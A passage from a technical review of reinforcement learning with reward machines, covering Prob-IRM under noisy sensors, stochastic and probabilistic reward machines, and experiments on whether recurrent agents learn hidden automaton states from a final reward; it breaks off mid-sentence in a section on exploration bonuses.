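Prob-IRM scales all penalties to add up to a fixed budget, 3,200 by default. A transition adds 2 to the length of the rules and each condition on it adds 1, so a transition with one condition is worthwhile if it fixes examples carrying more than about 0.1% of the total penalty. With a budget of 100, that threshold would be 3%. On the coffee-and-mail task, budgets of 100 and 200 produced machines too simple to solve the task reliably. Larger budgets did better, but their results varied more between runs.

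ISA finds the smallest machine by adding states only when no smaller machine fits. This doesn't work with finite penalties, because the search could stop at a tiny machine and treat the examples that machine doesn't fit as noise. Prob-IRM therefore lets ILASP use up to ten states from the start.

### Rewarding the agent for probable progress

While acting, the agent keeps a belief over the states of its learned machine and feeds it to a PPO policy along with its position. It uses independent belief updating, which wrongly counts correlated evidence as independent. For example, two more alarms in the same cell raise the belief in "coffee in hand" from 0.65 to 0.96. Parac and colleagues found that this error did little harm in their experiments.

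The training reward also comes from the belief. At each step, the agent receives the change in its belief in success minus the change in its belief in failure. Prob-IRM adds potential-based shaping to this, with the potential

Φ(u) = |U| − d(u)

where |U| is the number of machine states and d(u) is the smallest number of transitions from u to success. The agent averages this potential over its belief ũ, which gives Φ̃(ũ) = Σ ũ[u] · Φ(u), and receives the extra reward γΦ̃(ũ′) − Φ̃(ũ).

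Suppose the state machine for the coffee task has four states: "no coffee", "coffee in hand", success and failure. The first three have potentials of 2, 3 and 4, and γ = 0.9. If an agent that is sure it has no coffee gets an alarm that is 65% likely to be real, its average potential becomes 0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 3 = 2.65, so it receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 2.65 − 2 = 0.385. If nothing had happened, it would have received 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2.

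The handcrafted coffee machine in the paper has one more transition, which leads directly from "no coffee" to success if coffee and office are both true. Both unfinished stages are then one transition from success and have a potential of 3, so picking up coffee earns no more than idling, and the agent earns more only when its belief in success rises. An agent that goes from being sure it has no coffee to giving "coffee in hand" and success a 50% chance each receives 0.9 × 3.5 − 3 = 0.15.

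Failure has a potential of minus infinity, or in practice a very low number. Success and failure therefore have different potentials, so the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policies doesn't strictly cover this version.

### Noticing that the machine is wrong

ISA looks for a new machine after a single contradiction. With faulty sensors that would mean searching after almost every false alarm, so Prob-IRM compares the agent's belief at the end of each episode with how the episode really ended:

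error = −log(probability that the belief gave to the actual ending)

Suppose the current machine treats any visit to the office as success. The agent goes there without coffee and is 95% sure it has succeeded. It gave the true outcome, an unfinished task, a probability of only 5%, so the error is 3.0. With a correct machine and a coffee sensor of confidence 0.8, the agent is about 80% sure of success after a successful delivery, and the error is 0.22.

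After a minimum number of episodes, Prob-IRM searches again if the average error since the last search exceeds 0.6. It adopts the new machine only if that machine scores better, and the agent then relearns its policy from scratch. Thresholds from 0 to 2 gave similar results.

Shaping can help expose an incorrect reward machine. Parać and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that shaping encourages the agent to do what the machine rewards, which produces more traces that contradict the machine.

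Finite penalties create a problem that ISA doesn't have. In a constructed example, the agent has to visit either A or B. Each transition adds 6 to the total that the learner minimises, and the penalties add up to 10. A machine that accepts both locations needs a second transition, so the learner gets a lower total by accepting one and taking the penalty for the other. As new traces shift the penalties, the learner can switch between A and B forever. However, each switch takes more traces than the last, and the hundredth would take about 500 million new ones. The researchers consider endless switching unlikely in practice.

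### Results in the office and the water world

In the main experiments, Parac and colleagues made only the sensor for the first required event noisy, except in the coffee-and-mail task, where they made both the coffee and mail sensors noisy. They tested confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. They used five sets of ten random maps in the office, and five random seeds in the water world of moving coloured balls.

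| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | succeeds at all three levels | succeeds only at 1.0 | never succeeds consistently |
| Coffee and mail | succeeds at all three levels | succeeds only at 1.0 | fails |
| A, B, C, D in order | succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, less reliable at 0.8 | succeeds only at 1.0 | fails |
| Red, green, blue in order | succeeds at all three levels | succeeds only at 1.0 | learns much more slowly |
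| Red before green, blue at any time | succeeds at all three levels | succeeds only at 1.0 | succeeds, but learns more slowly |
| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | succeeds at all three levels | fails even at 1.0 | makes no progress |

The researchers also trained agents with a correct handcrafted machine and the same noisy sensors. Prob-IRM eventually performed about as well as these agents on every task except visiting A, B, C and D at a confidence of 0.8, where one particularly difficult set of maps lowered its performance. In the office, Prob-IRM took longer to learn because it had to find the machine first.

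ISA's failure on the four-colour task is weak evidence against the method. The researchers trained agents in parallel and gave ISA all the contradictory traces from a training round at once, which made the search so large that it timed out. ISA had done better on this task in its original experiments.

Recurrent PPO received the same sensor probabilities as Prob-IRM but had to learn for itself what to remember. It failed in the office even with perfect sensors, so noise can't be the main reason. Its lack of shaping rewards doesn't explain the gap in the coffee task either, because Prob-IRM reached similar final performance without them, only more slowly. The recurrent network had a memory of 32 numbers, and its training settings came from a random search on the coffee task. A better-tuned network might have done better, especially since this one learned two of the water-world tasks.

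### When more sensors fail or the task gets longer

When Parac and colleagues made the coffee, office and decoration sensors all noisy in the coffee task, Prob-IRM did better than a handcrafted machine that described the task correctly. On the example grid, sensors with a confidence of 0.8 would give a false coffee alarm about every 210 steps and a false office alarm about every 430, while episodes last up to 500 steps. A false coffee alarm raises the belief in "coffee in hand" to 0.8. An office alarm then raises the belief in success to 0.64, which ends the episode because the agent stops once its belief in success or failure reaches 0.5. Belief in success built up more slowly with the learned machine, so the agent stopped early less often.

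The 2024 version of the method used tables of values instead of neural networks, and the researchers put its practical limit at a confidence of about 0.75 with all three sensors noisy. At a confidence of 0.5, training didn't finish within 24 hours. Shaping helped more as noise increased in that version, while in the 2026 version it helped about equally at every noise level, probably because the agent collects many more traces before its first search.

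Parac and colleagues also tried naive tracking, with two different thresholds for treating an event as true. At a confidence of 0.8, every alarm gives its event a probability of 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 therefore accepts every alarm and worked well in the coffee task, while a threshold of 0.9 rejects every alarm and left the program with no events to learn from. ISA also accepts every alarm but does badly with noise, so the success at 0.7 suggests that much of Prob-IRM's advantage in this task comes from tolerating wrong examples when it learns the machine, and less from tracking a belief.

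Agents whose sensors had a confidence of 0.8 learned to visit up to three locations in order, but their performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. Parac and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of successful traces without errors. If each required event appears in a sampled trace with a probability of 0.8, then 51% of samples contain all the events for three locations, 41% for four and 33% for five. That decline is too gradual to explain the sharp drop by itself. A longer task also leaves more time for false alarms and needs a machine with more states.

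Search time also grows with difficulty. In the coffee task, ILASP took less than 0.01% of training time. In the task of visiting A, B, C and D, it averaged 1.75% at a confidence of 0.9 and 27% at 0.8, with a maximum of 75%.

The researchers also replaced the simulated sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The coffee classifier had an average F1 score of 0.94 (F1 combines missed events and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), but the office classifier scored 0.72 and the decoration classifier 0.59. With these classifiers, both Prob-IRM and the handcrafted machine ended below the best possible performance in the coffee task, and Prob-IRM did slightly worse. The classifiers' errors are closer to a real detector's than the fixed error rates in the main experiments are, and knowing the correct machine was not enough to overcome them.

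### What the agent still knows for certain

Prob-IRM makes three assumptions about its setting:

- Given the sensor readings, the propositions are independent, and the probability of each depends only on its own sensor.
- The agent always knows whether an episode has ended and whether it ended in success or failure.
- Success is worth 1, failure −1 and everything else 0.

The most important assumption is that the learner knows how each episode truly ended. This outcome determines whether the trace counts as a success, a failure or an unfinished task, and the relearning test compares the belief with it. If the outcomes were noisy as well, the learner would have nothing reliable to check its machine against. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could judge whether a task is complete. This takes less work than labelling every event, but someone still has to watch each training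 episode to the end.

A reward machine can fit every outcome and still miss part of the task. If the agent can reach the office only by passing through the coffee location, "go to the office" fits all the traces, and Prob-IRM leaves out the coffee. Sensor errors could help, because when the sensor fails to detect the coffee, the two events no longer always appear together in the traces.

*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* instead uses a method that converts uncertain event labels into definite ones and refines its estimate of the labelling function as it learns the reward machine. The method relies on the agent returning to the same states, which is difficult in a continuous environment.

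If a person can describe the task in words, the agent may not need to learn the reward machine from traces. Parac and Ardon had a language model write 120 reward machines from task descriptions. Of these, 114 were equivalent to the experts' versions and the other six were malformed.

### When the reward varies

Suppose the sensors work perfectly, but the reward for the same delivery is 0.95 on one day and 1.08 on another. A learner that assumes fixed rewards either finds no machine that fits or adds states to explain differences caused only by chance.

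*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* handles this by attaching a probability distribution to each transition instead of a fixed number. In its main example, a mining gridworld, the agent has to fetch equipment, find gold or platinum, and take it to a market where prices fluctuate. Platinum is worth slightly more on average. Only the average rewards affect which policy is optimal, so the learner doesn't need to recover the full distributions.

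The algorithm requires a bound ε on how far a reward can be from its average. With ε = 0.1, rewards of 0.95 and 1.08 could have the same average, because any average between 0.98 and 1.05 is within 0.1 of both. When a new trace doesn't fit, the algorithm first tries to adjust the average rewards without changing the machine's structure. If no adjustment works, a constraint solver searches for the smallest machine that puts every recorded reward within ε of its average.

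The researchers proved that the learned machine converges to one with the correct average rewards, as long as noise can't completely hide a difference between two averages. Noise could hide the difference if, for example, one reward varied evenly between 0 and 1 and another between 0.1 and 0.2. With ε = 0.5, a single average of 0.5 fits every value of both, so the algorithm could merge them although their true averages are 0.5 and 0.15.

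In the mining task, the algorithm converged to an optimal policy faster than a simpler method that repeated each puzzling episode 20 times and averaged the rewards. A learner for ordinary reward machines kept building larger machines until it ran out of time. In a crop-farming task, the averaging method got stuck because the same sequence of events rarely recurred. When the researchers removed the noise, all three methods did about equally well.

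### When the machine moves at random

In a probabilistic reward machine, the agent detects events correctly, but the machine's transition after each event is random. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, describe a warehouse robot that must collect and deliver an item. The item isn't ready 20% of the time, so arriving at the pickup point moves the reward machine to "has item" with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves its state unchanged. The delivery point is occupied 10% of the time.

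The robot knows these probabilities and sees the machine state after every step, so it always knows whether it has the item. It only has to learn how it moves around the warehouse. If it couldn't see the result, it would need a belief about whether it had the item, like the agent with a lidded cup and a dispenser that may be empty.

Lin and Zhang measure how quickly it learns by its regret, the total expected reward it loses over K episodes by not following an optimal policy from the start:

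Regret(K) = Σₖ [V*(sₖ) − V^πₖ(sₖ)]

where sₖ is the starting state of episode k, V* is the expected reward of an optimal policy from there, and V^πₖ is that of the policy the agent used. They prove that, with high probability and up to constant and logarithmic factors, the regret of their algorithm is at most

√(HOAT) + H²O²A^(3/2) + H√T

where H is the length of an episode, O the number of possible observations, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. Over a long run, the part with √(HOAT) dominates. Four times as many steps then only doubles the bound on total regret, so the bound on the average loss per step halves.

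Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound doesn't depend on the number of machine states, Q. A standard algorithm that treats each pair of observation and machine state as unrelated to the others can't guarantee a bound below about √(HQOAT), which is three times as high for a machine with nine states. The new algorithm avoids this because it is given the machine's transition probabilities, so it can average over the possible next machine states and has to estimate only how actions change the observation. A step taken before pickup therefore also improves its estimates for the delivery stage, much as counterfactual updates do in the office gridworld.

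No algorithm can do better than √(HOAT) in general, and the new bound matches this up to logarithmic factors once T reaches H³O³A². With five actions, and assuming each cell is one observation, that threshold is about 13 million steps for the 3-by-3 warehouse with 9-step episodes and about 1.3 billion for the 5-by-5 warehouse with 15-step episodes.

In experiments on warehouses of 3 by 3, 4 by 4 and 5 by 5 cells, the algorithm had lower regret than a standard method that learned on the pairs, and the gap widened as the grids and episodes grew. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) derives regret bounds for probabilistic reward machines whose dynamics are initially unknown, in tasks that continue indefinitely and where the agent's performance is measured by its average reward.

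## Hidden automata: whether a final reward alone teaches an agent to track progress

Parac and colleagues' agent had unreliable sensors, but it also had a list of named events and a program that searched for a reward machine. Allchin's agent had neither the list nor the program. It received only a stream of symbols and one reward at the end. The symbols contained no errors, so if the agent failed to track its progress, the cause was how it learned, not missing information.

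### A machine driven partly by chance

The hidden machine is a deterministic finite automaton, which works like a reward machine that gives a reward only at the end. It has a set of states Q, a set of symbols Σ, a transition function δ, a start state q₀ and a set F of accepting states. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability c; otherwise the environment picks one at random. The symbol aₜ then moves the automaton from qₜ to δ(qₜ, aₜ). After T steps, the agent gets a reward of 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. In most experiments, c was 1/2 and training episodes lasted 4 to 32 steps.

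The agent sees every symbol, whether the current choice is its own, and how many steps remain. It never sees the automaton's state, but it could work out the state from the symbols if it had learned the automaton's rule. Some symbols are random because an agent with full control could memorise one accepting string and repeat it without tracking anything.

Two kinds of task recur in the experiments. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the agent succeeds if the final string contains an even number of 1s. In the remainder tasks, which Allchin calls counters, the symbols are the digits of a binary number, and the automaton keeps the remainder after division by k. Each new digit a changes the remainder q to 2q + a, reduced modulo k. With k = 3, the string 10 represents 2 and leaves a remainder of 2. Appending a 1 gives 101, which represents 5 and also leaves a remainder of 2.

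### The best score an agent could get

Because the experimenter knows the automaton, the best achievable success rate can be computed by working backwards from the end. Let V(q, r) be the chance of success under optimal play from state q with r steps left:

V(q, 0) = 1 if q is in F, and 0 otherwise

V(q, r) = c · maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) · averageₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

The first part of the second line covers steps on which the agent chooses, and the second part covers random ones.

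In the parity task with c = 1/2, V(even, 0) = 1 and V(odd, 0) = 0. With one step left, an agent that gets to choose can always make the count even, while a random symbol does so half the time. The value is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75 from either state. With two steps left, both possible next states are worth 0.75, so the value is again 0.75, and the same holds for episodes of any length. Only the last step affects the result, so the agent needs to know whether the count so far is odd only if it controls that step. Nothing it did earlier makes a difference if the last symbol is random.

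Allchin divides an agent's success rate by V(q₀, T) to get its oracle-normalised reward, where 1 is optimal. An agent that chooses at random can look partly successful on this scale. It succeeds in half of all parity episodes, so it scores 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67. When k = 3, an optimal agent succeeds about 69% of the time, and random play scores about 0.48.

### Reading the state from the network

The second measurement is a state probe, a linear classifier that Allchin trains to predict the automaton's true state from the activations just before the layer that chooses actions. The probe's score is its accuracy on new episodes minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. If the count is even 60% of the time and the probe is right 80% of the time, the score is 0.20. The maximum score is therefore lower for an agent that keeps the automaton in one state most of the time, even if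 the agent's memory is perfect.

The third measurement tests whether the network is capable of tracking the state. Allchin trained each type of network on random strings with the correct state given at every step. A gated recurrent unit learned both kinds of task perfectly and stayed accurate on strings four times as long as those in training. A network that saw only a short window of recent symbols dropped to chance on longer strings, and a plain transformer reached only 0.55 on long parity strings. These results agree with the theory in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) that a classical recurrent network can hold the current state in memory and apply one transition at a time, whereas transformers have no such direct method. So when a recurrent agent fails the probe after reinforcement learning, the failure is not due to a lack of capacity.

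### What two training algorithms learned

Allchin first used A2C, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm than PPO, and the probe stayed at chance for every type of network. Before testing PPO, Allchin wrote down two possible explanations. Either A2C was too weak, or the final reward itself was the problem, in which case changing how credit is shared among the agent's choices should matter more than changing the algorithm. The table shows averages over five runs with a recurrent network. "Equal" credit gives every choice the full final reward, and "discounted" credit gives earlier choices less.

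| Algorithm and credit | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gap | k = 3: reward | k = 3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, equal | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, equal | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

On parity, A2C did no better than random play under either scheme, while PPO improved both the reward and the probe result. This overturned the first conclusion. The evidence is less clear for k = 3, where PPO's lead on the probe with discounted credit was only 0.06 and the uncertainty on each figure was about 0.12. PPO's learning was also incomplete. Networks trained directly on the correct states had gaps of about 0.48 for parity and 0.60 for k = 3.

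Longer training helped A2C for k = 3 but not on parity. With five times as many updates and ten runs per task, its reward for k = 3 rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe gap from 0.02 to 0.34. On parity, reward stayed at 0.67 and the gap at 0.02 to the end of training, although parity has only two states to distinguish and k = 3 has three.

Potential-based shaping got A2C past this point. Allchin used the optimal value V as the potential, and the probe gap reached 0.30 on parity and 0.35 for k = 3, about as high as for agents trained to predict the true state alongside their task (0.28 and 0.36). Computing this potential requires knowing the hidden automaton, so the result helps explain the problem more than it solves it. It indicates that the agent can learn the state when rewards arrive soon after the choices that earned them.

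### Hints about the state

An easier method is to train the network to predict the next symbol as an extra task, which requires no knowledge of the automaton. This is useless in the basic testbed because the symbols are random and don't depend on the state, so tracking the state doesn't improve the predictions.

Allchin then let the environment show, with probability β at each step, a colour that depends on the current state. For k = 5, agents with the prediction task scored a reward of 0.50 and a probe gap of 0.14 without these hints, and 0.93 and 0.47 with β = 0.1. More frequent hints did not improve the results further. Most of the improvement came from the hints, because agents that saw them but had no prediction task reached 0.90 and 0.38. The prediction task helped more on episodes of 65 to 128 steps, longer than any in training, where it raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.80.

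Allchin describes this as a sharp threshold, but the smallest non-zero β in the experiments was 0.1, so the change could be gradual below that. A hint every ten steps or so also makes the task easier, because the agent may only have to track what has happened since the last hint.

### Larger counters

PPO was less successful on larger remainder tasks. The last column compares its probe gap with that of agents also trained to predict the true state. All figures are averages of five runs.

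| k | PPO's reward | Reward gained by also predicting the state | Share of the state recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

The decline is uneven, with no clear trend between k = 5 and k = 9, and rewards varied widely between runs. The supervised networks were perfect for every k, so networks could represent the larger remainders, but these were harder to learn from reward.

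Allchin designed four more tasks to test rival explanations of what makes a task difficult. In the first, the agent had to pass through the stages of a software workflow. In the second, an early event switched on a bit that the automaton had to keep until the end. The third required a minimum number of events. In the fourth, the agent had to bring a running total back to zero and could use a "hold" symbol that left the total unchanged. PPO solved all four. Neither the number of states nor the distance between an event and its reward could explain the failures, since parity is hard with only two states, while avoiding three zeros in a row is easy with four.

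### Permutation automata and vanishing credit

The explanation that held up best concerns whether earlier symbols can stop affecting the automaton's state. In a permutation automaton, no symbol sends two different states to the same state. Parity is an example, because a 0 leaves both states alone and a 1 swaps them, so every past symbol still affects the current state. The remainder tasks with odd k are permutation automata too. With k = 2, the remainder is just the last digit, so the symbol 1 leads to the same state from every state, whatever came before. An agent can solve that task by remembering only the last symbol.

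Tracking such automata is a standard test for sequence models. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026), the state is the running product of inputs from a mathematical group, with parity as the smallest case. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses rearrangements of five objects, because any other state-tracking task in the same complexity class can be converted into it. Both tasks require the correct state after each input, whereas Allchin's agent gets a single bit at the end.

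That bit is hard to learn because random symbols destroy the link between an early choice and the outcome. Suppose the agent chooses a 1 in the parity task and the environment later adds one random symbol. The final count is then equally likely to be odd or even, whatever the agent chose, so the reward carries no information about the choice. The last step is no easier to learn from. Choosing 1 there succeeds exactly when the count so far is odd, which is half the time, so both choices succeed equally often for an agent that doesn't yet keep a count.

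Allchin turns this into a bound. Let dₜ be the difference in success probability between the agent's best and worst choice at step t, with s steps still to come. Then on average

E[dₜ] ≤ 2√|Q| · (c + (1 − c)σ)ˢ

where |Q| is the number of states and σ, which has to be below 1, is the factor by which one random symbol shrinks the differences between states. The contribution of a choice to the policy's update is at most proportional to dₜ. For parity σ is 0, which leaves cˢ, the chance that the agent controls every remaining step. Ten steps from the end with c = 1/2, that is about one in a thousand.

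The bound assumes that the agent's later choices don't react to the symbols, which is true of an untrained policy. It need not hold for a policy that does react. In the parity task, for example, an agent can cancel a random symbol by repeating it at its next turn, which requires a memory of recent symbols but no count. The argument therefore explains a slow start but doesn't prove that the task is unlearnable. It fits the results with longer training, since a single random symbol removes all influence in the parity task but only halves it in the remainder tasks. It doesn't explain why k = 11 is so much harder than k = 3, because each random symbol halves the influence in both.

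The coffee task from the office gridworld is easy by this criterion, because picking up coffee leads to "coffee in hand" from both unfinished stages and random wandering afterwards doesn't undo it. Parac and colleagues' recurrent PPO agent still failed at the task, probably in part because a wandering agent rarely delivers coffee, whereas random play wins half of all parity episodes. An agent can fail to learn because rewards are rare or because they are uninformative, and Allchin's testbed mostly isolates the second problem.

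The difference between the tasks may also explain an older and more encouraging result. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent Q-learning agents in a T-shaped maze, where a clue at the start indicates which way to turn at the end of a 50-cell corridor. As the agents' returns rose, their memories carried more information about the true state, and no network with less than 5 bits of it (out of a possible 6.7) reached the best return. The memories also lost information about irrelevant variables that the researchers had added. In this maze, the clue keeps its full effect on the reward until the agent turns, as in the task with a bit that stays on. The agents also had little trouble finding the reward, because their exploration policy favoured walking down the corridor.

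### A test on 153 new automata

An explanation drawn from a few hand-built tasks may fit only those tasks, so Allchin generated 153 random automata with 3 to 7 states. Allchin first predicted from each transition function whether the agent would fail to track the state, then trained recurrent PPO agents, with five runs per automaton. An agent counted as failing if its probe recovered less than half of the available state information.

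Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 failed, as did 20 of the other 50. Permutation structure is therefore a useful warning sign, with a precision of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.89), but automata without it often fail too. These rates depend on the mix of automata. Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata that the agent could steer only poorly, a type that makes up about 1% of suitable random ones.

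A second part of the prediction did not survive. Allchin had measured how much partial control is worth as

L = (V_optimal − V_random) / (V_full control − V_random)

which is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 for parity. In the 15 original tasks, being a permutation automaton with L of at most 0.5 separated the hard tasks from the easy ones perfectly. On the new automata, many that this rule classed as easy turned out to be hard, and Allchin dropped it.

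Most of these failures would have been visible from the reward, without a probe. An earlier analysis of the same automata counted 109 failures, with a median normalised reward of 0.45, and only two scored above 0.85. The test is good evidence that agents often don't learn the state of a permutation automaton, but much weaker evidence of how often an agent earns a high reward without learning the state.

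### What a linear probe can miss

A low probe score could also mean that the network stores the state in a form the probe can't read. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) stored two yes-or-no values in a 64-dimensional vector and trained probes to tell whether the values were equal. A linear probe scored 0.501, no better than guessing, while a quadratic probe, which can multiply activations together, scored 1.000. A linear probe would fail in the same way on a network that stored the parity of each half of a string separately, even though those two values determine the parity of the whole string.

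Something similar happened with a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. In earlier work, linear probes classified squares as black, white or empty with only about 75% accuracy, while nonlinear probes reached about 98%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained a linear probe to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and it was right 99.5% of the time. The earlier linear probes did worse because they were trained to predict colour, which depends on both the disc's owner and whose turn it is, the same kind of combination as in Lee and Kondor's example.

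Allchin checked for both problems. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network left 103 of the 106 failures in place. Allchin also merged states that never call for different play, so that the probe was not tested on distinctions the agent had no use for, but this changed none of the failures. A third check, using random strings instead of the agent's own episodes, raised the number of failures to 112 because some agents had scored well only by keeping the automaton in a few states. The choice of probe is therefore unlikely to have produced the main result, though a network could still store the state in a way that none of these probes can read.

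A high probe score can also mislead, because the network may hold information it never uses. Allchin tested whether the network uses the state by editing the activations to encode a different one. In seven agents that had learned the state with the help of an extra training task, 32% to 68% of edits changed the action to the one the automaton specified, depending on the agent. Random edits of the same size did so at most 21% of the time.

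### Missing progress and unused progress

The probe lets Allchin separate two kinds of failure. In a perception gap, the network could represent the state, but the probe can't find it in the trained agent. In a planning gap, the state is there, but the agent still acts badly. The contrast shows in two tasks, one where the agent has to complete a barcode so that its check digit is valid and one where it has to end a string with 101. The two tasks' agents were nearly indistinguishable by behaviour, but the probe recovered 0.03 of the state in the barcode task and 0.65 in the 101 task. Of the 153 random automata, 106 showed perception gaps and 21 showed planning gaps, and agents solved the remaining 26.

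An agent with a perception gap needs a better signal about the state, such as the coloured hints, or a task that is easier to steer. Adding a hold symbol to the k = 5 task raised the reward from 0.50 to 0.89 and the probe gap from 0.17 to 0.27 in three runs, although the automaton was still a permutation automaton. Neither a better signal nor an easier task addresses a planning gap, where the agent already has the information but has to learn how to use it.

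### Checksums and office work

The barcode task comes from a set of automata reconstructed by a standard algorithm from labelled examples of real rules and records, rather than designed by hand. Another automaton in the set tests whether a binary number is divisible by 7, and PPO did as badly on it as on the matching remainder task, with a reward of 0.65. On the barcode automaton, which has 20 states and 10 symbols, the probe stayed at chance in every version of the test, and a supervised network learned the state perfectly only with ten times the usual amount of data.

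The other source was seven public logs of real procedures, including procurement, loan applications, hospital billing and traffic fines. None produced a permutation automaton, and PPO learned all of them. This suggests that ordinary workflows rarely have the structure that makes learning hard, which makes sense because an approved application usually stays approved. But the evidence is thin, because five of the seven logs produced automata with only two states, far simpler than the procedures behind them. Allchin chose the checksums because they were likely to be hard, so they show that the hard structure exists in deployed code but not that it is common.

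### A small test on language models

Allchin also ran the test on Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight language models from 2024. The models received the steps as text, with arbitrary words in place of the digits, and had to answer in one word, without writing out any reasoning.

Before any training, a probe could read part of the state in short episodes. With k = 5 and 8 steps, its balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the states) was 0.61, where chance is 0.20. At 24 steps, it was close to chance. Fine-tuning the models to predict the state didn't solve the problem at that length, and the largest model (14 billion parameters) did about as well as the smallest (1.5 billion).

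Reinforcement learning gave mixed results. For k = 5, 300 rounds of PPO produced no upward trend in reward. In another task, with k = 7 and the agent controlling 80% of the steps, five of six runs reached roughly the optimal reward. Four of these then collapsed to below random play, and the fifth fell back to a middling level. In two of the collapsed models, probes could still decode the state with accuracies of 0.78 and 0.90, so these models encoded the state but failed to use it to choose good actions.

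No model earned a high reward while lacking the state. In short episodes the models had part of the state from the start, and in long ones even supervised training recovered little of it, so there was no clean case to test. The experiment also did not let models write out their reasoning, which excluded the most obvious solution, keeping the count in their own text. We can therefore infer little from the results about how current agents, which do write out their reasoning, keep track of long tasks.

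### Judging an agent by its reward

The k = 7 task shows how little a good score can prove. Allchin computed the best reward available to an agent that remembers only the most recent symbols:

| What the agent remembers | Best possible share of the optimal reward |
|---|---|
| nothing (random play) | 0.18 |
| the last symbol | 0.71 |
| the last two symbols | 0.76 |
| the last four symbols | 0.96 |
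| the full state | 1.00 |

An agent can score 0.95 by remembering only four symbols, though an evaluator could reasonably take that score as a sign that it had learned to track remainders. Evaluators can compare scores with ceilings like these, because an agent that reliably exceeds the ceiling for a given memory length must remember more than that. Testing on longer episodes than in training also helps. For k = 3, PPO agents with a recurrent network kept a reward of 0.75 on such episodes, while those with a short window of symbols dropped to 0.55, not far above random play.

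A final reward can also fail to teach an agent to use what it knows. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language models that gather evidence before answering. In one task, an object is under one of four cups. After lifting two cups without finding it, the agent should lift another, but a reward for correct answers is the same for a lucky guess as for a justified one. Before each action, the researchers had the models list the answers that were still possible. When the evidence was insufficient and a model had listed several answers, it still committed to one 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Training on the final reward lowered accuracy on average.

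Sin and colleagues instead used the simulator to compute the exact probability of each answer given the evidence so far, and rewarded each action according to what those probabilities justified. A guess between two equally likely cups then earned a penalty even if it was right. Accuracy rose by 17.1% on average, and the share of premature answers on turns with several listed possibilities fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%. The lists did not become consistently more accurate. As with the collapsed language models, the agents had the information but had not been acting on it, though here the researchers read it from the models' text rather than their activations. Like shaping with the optimal value, the method needs a simulator with access to the hidden answer.

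Evaluators who can't inspect a network's activations can still test its behaviour in more detail than total reward allows. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) compares pairs of sequences. A model that tracks the state should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and different continuations after two that lead to different states. In the parity task, an agent should treat 11 and 00 alike and 10 differently. An agent that encodes the count but ignores it would fail this test in the same way as one that never learned to count.

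## Invisible paths and distant cues: what the reward pays for and how often it pays

Allchin's agents received every symbol without searching for it. An agent in a maze has to find its information first, by trying cells or walking to where it can see a sign, and then remember it. Designers often encourage the search with an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar observations. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen tested how much such a bonus helps networks with different kinds of memory, and how that depends on what the task itself rewards.

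They trained six types of network with PPO. Two were gated designs, the GRU and the LSTM (long short-term memory). Three were newer designs from language modelling, RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2, which also keep a memory of fixed size but have a more nearly linear update. The sixth had no memory. They trained each network without a bonus and with each of two bonuses, in ten runs per combination, and used the same settings for every network on a given task. They measured success over the last fifth of training, with the agent always taking its most probable action.

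### Three tasks that need memory

In MysteryPath, an agent has to follow an invisible path across a grid to a goal that it can see. If it steps off the path, it returns to the start, but the path stays the same until the episode ends. The agent therefore has to try a cell, remember whether it was on the path, and, after a mistake, walk back along the cells it knows to be safe before trying another. It has 128 steps and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. *Memory Gym* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on paths of 7 to 14 cells.

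In MiniGrid Memory, the agent starts near an object such as a key or a ball. A corridor leads to a junction with an object on each side, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for going to the one that matches the first object. Guessing works half the time. In the main version, the agent sees only a 3-by-3 area, so it has to go and look at the first object before it sets off.

TinyReproduce shows the agent ten symbols from an alphabet of four, one at a time, and the agent has to repeat them in reverse order. The first mistake ends the episode, so random guessing succeeds about once in a million attempts. The symbols arrive on a fixed schedule whatever the agent does, so it has nothing to explore.

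### How the bonuses measure novelty

E3B gives a larger bonus the less an observation resembles the earlier ones in the same episode. An encoder φ turns each observation o into a list of numbers, and the bonus at step t is

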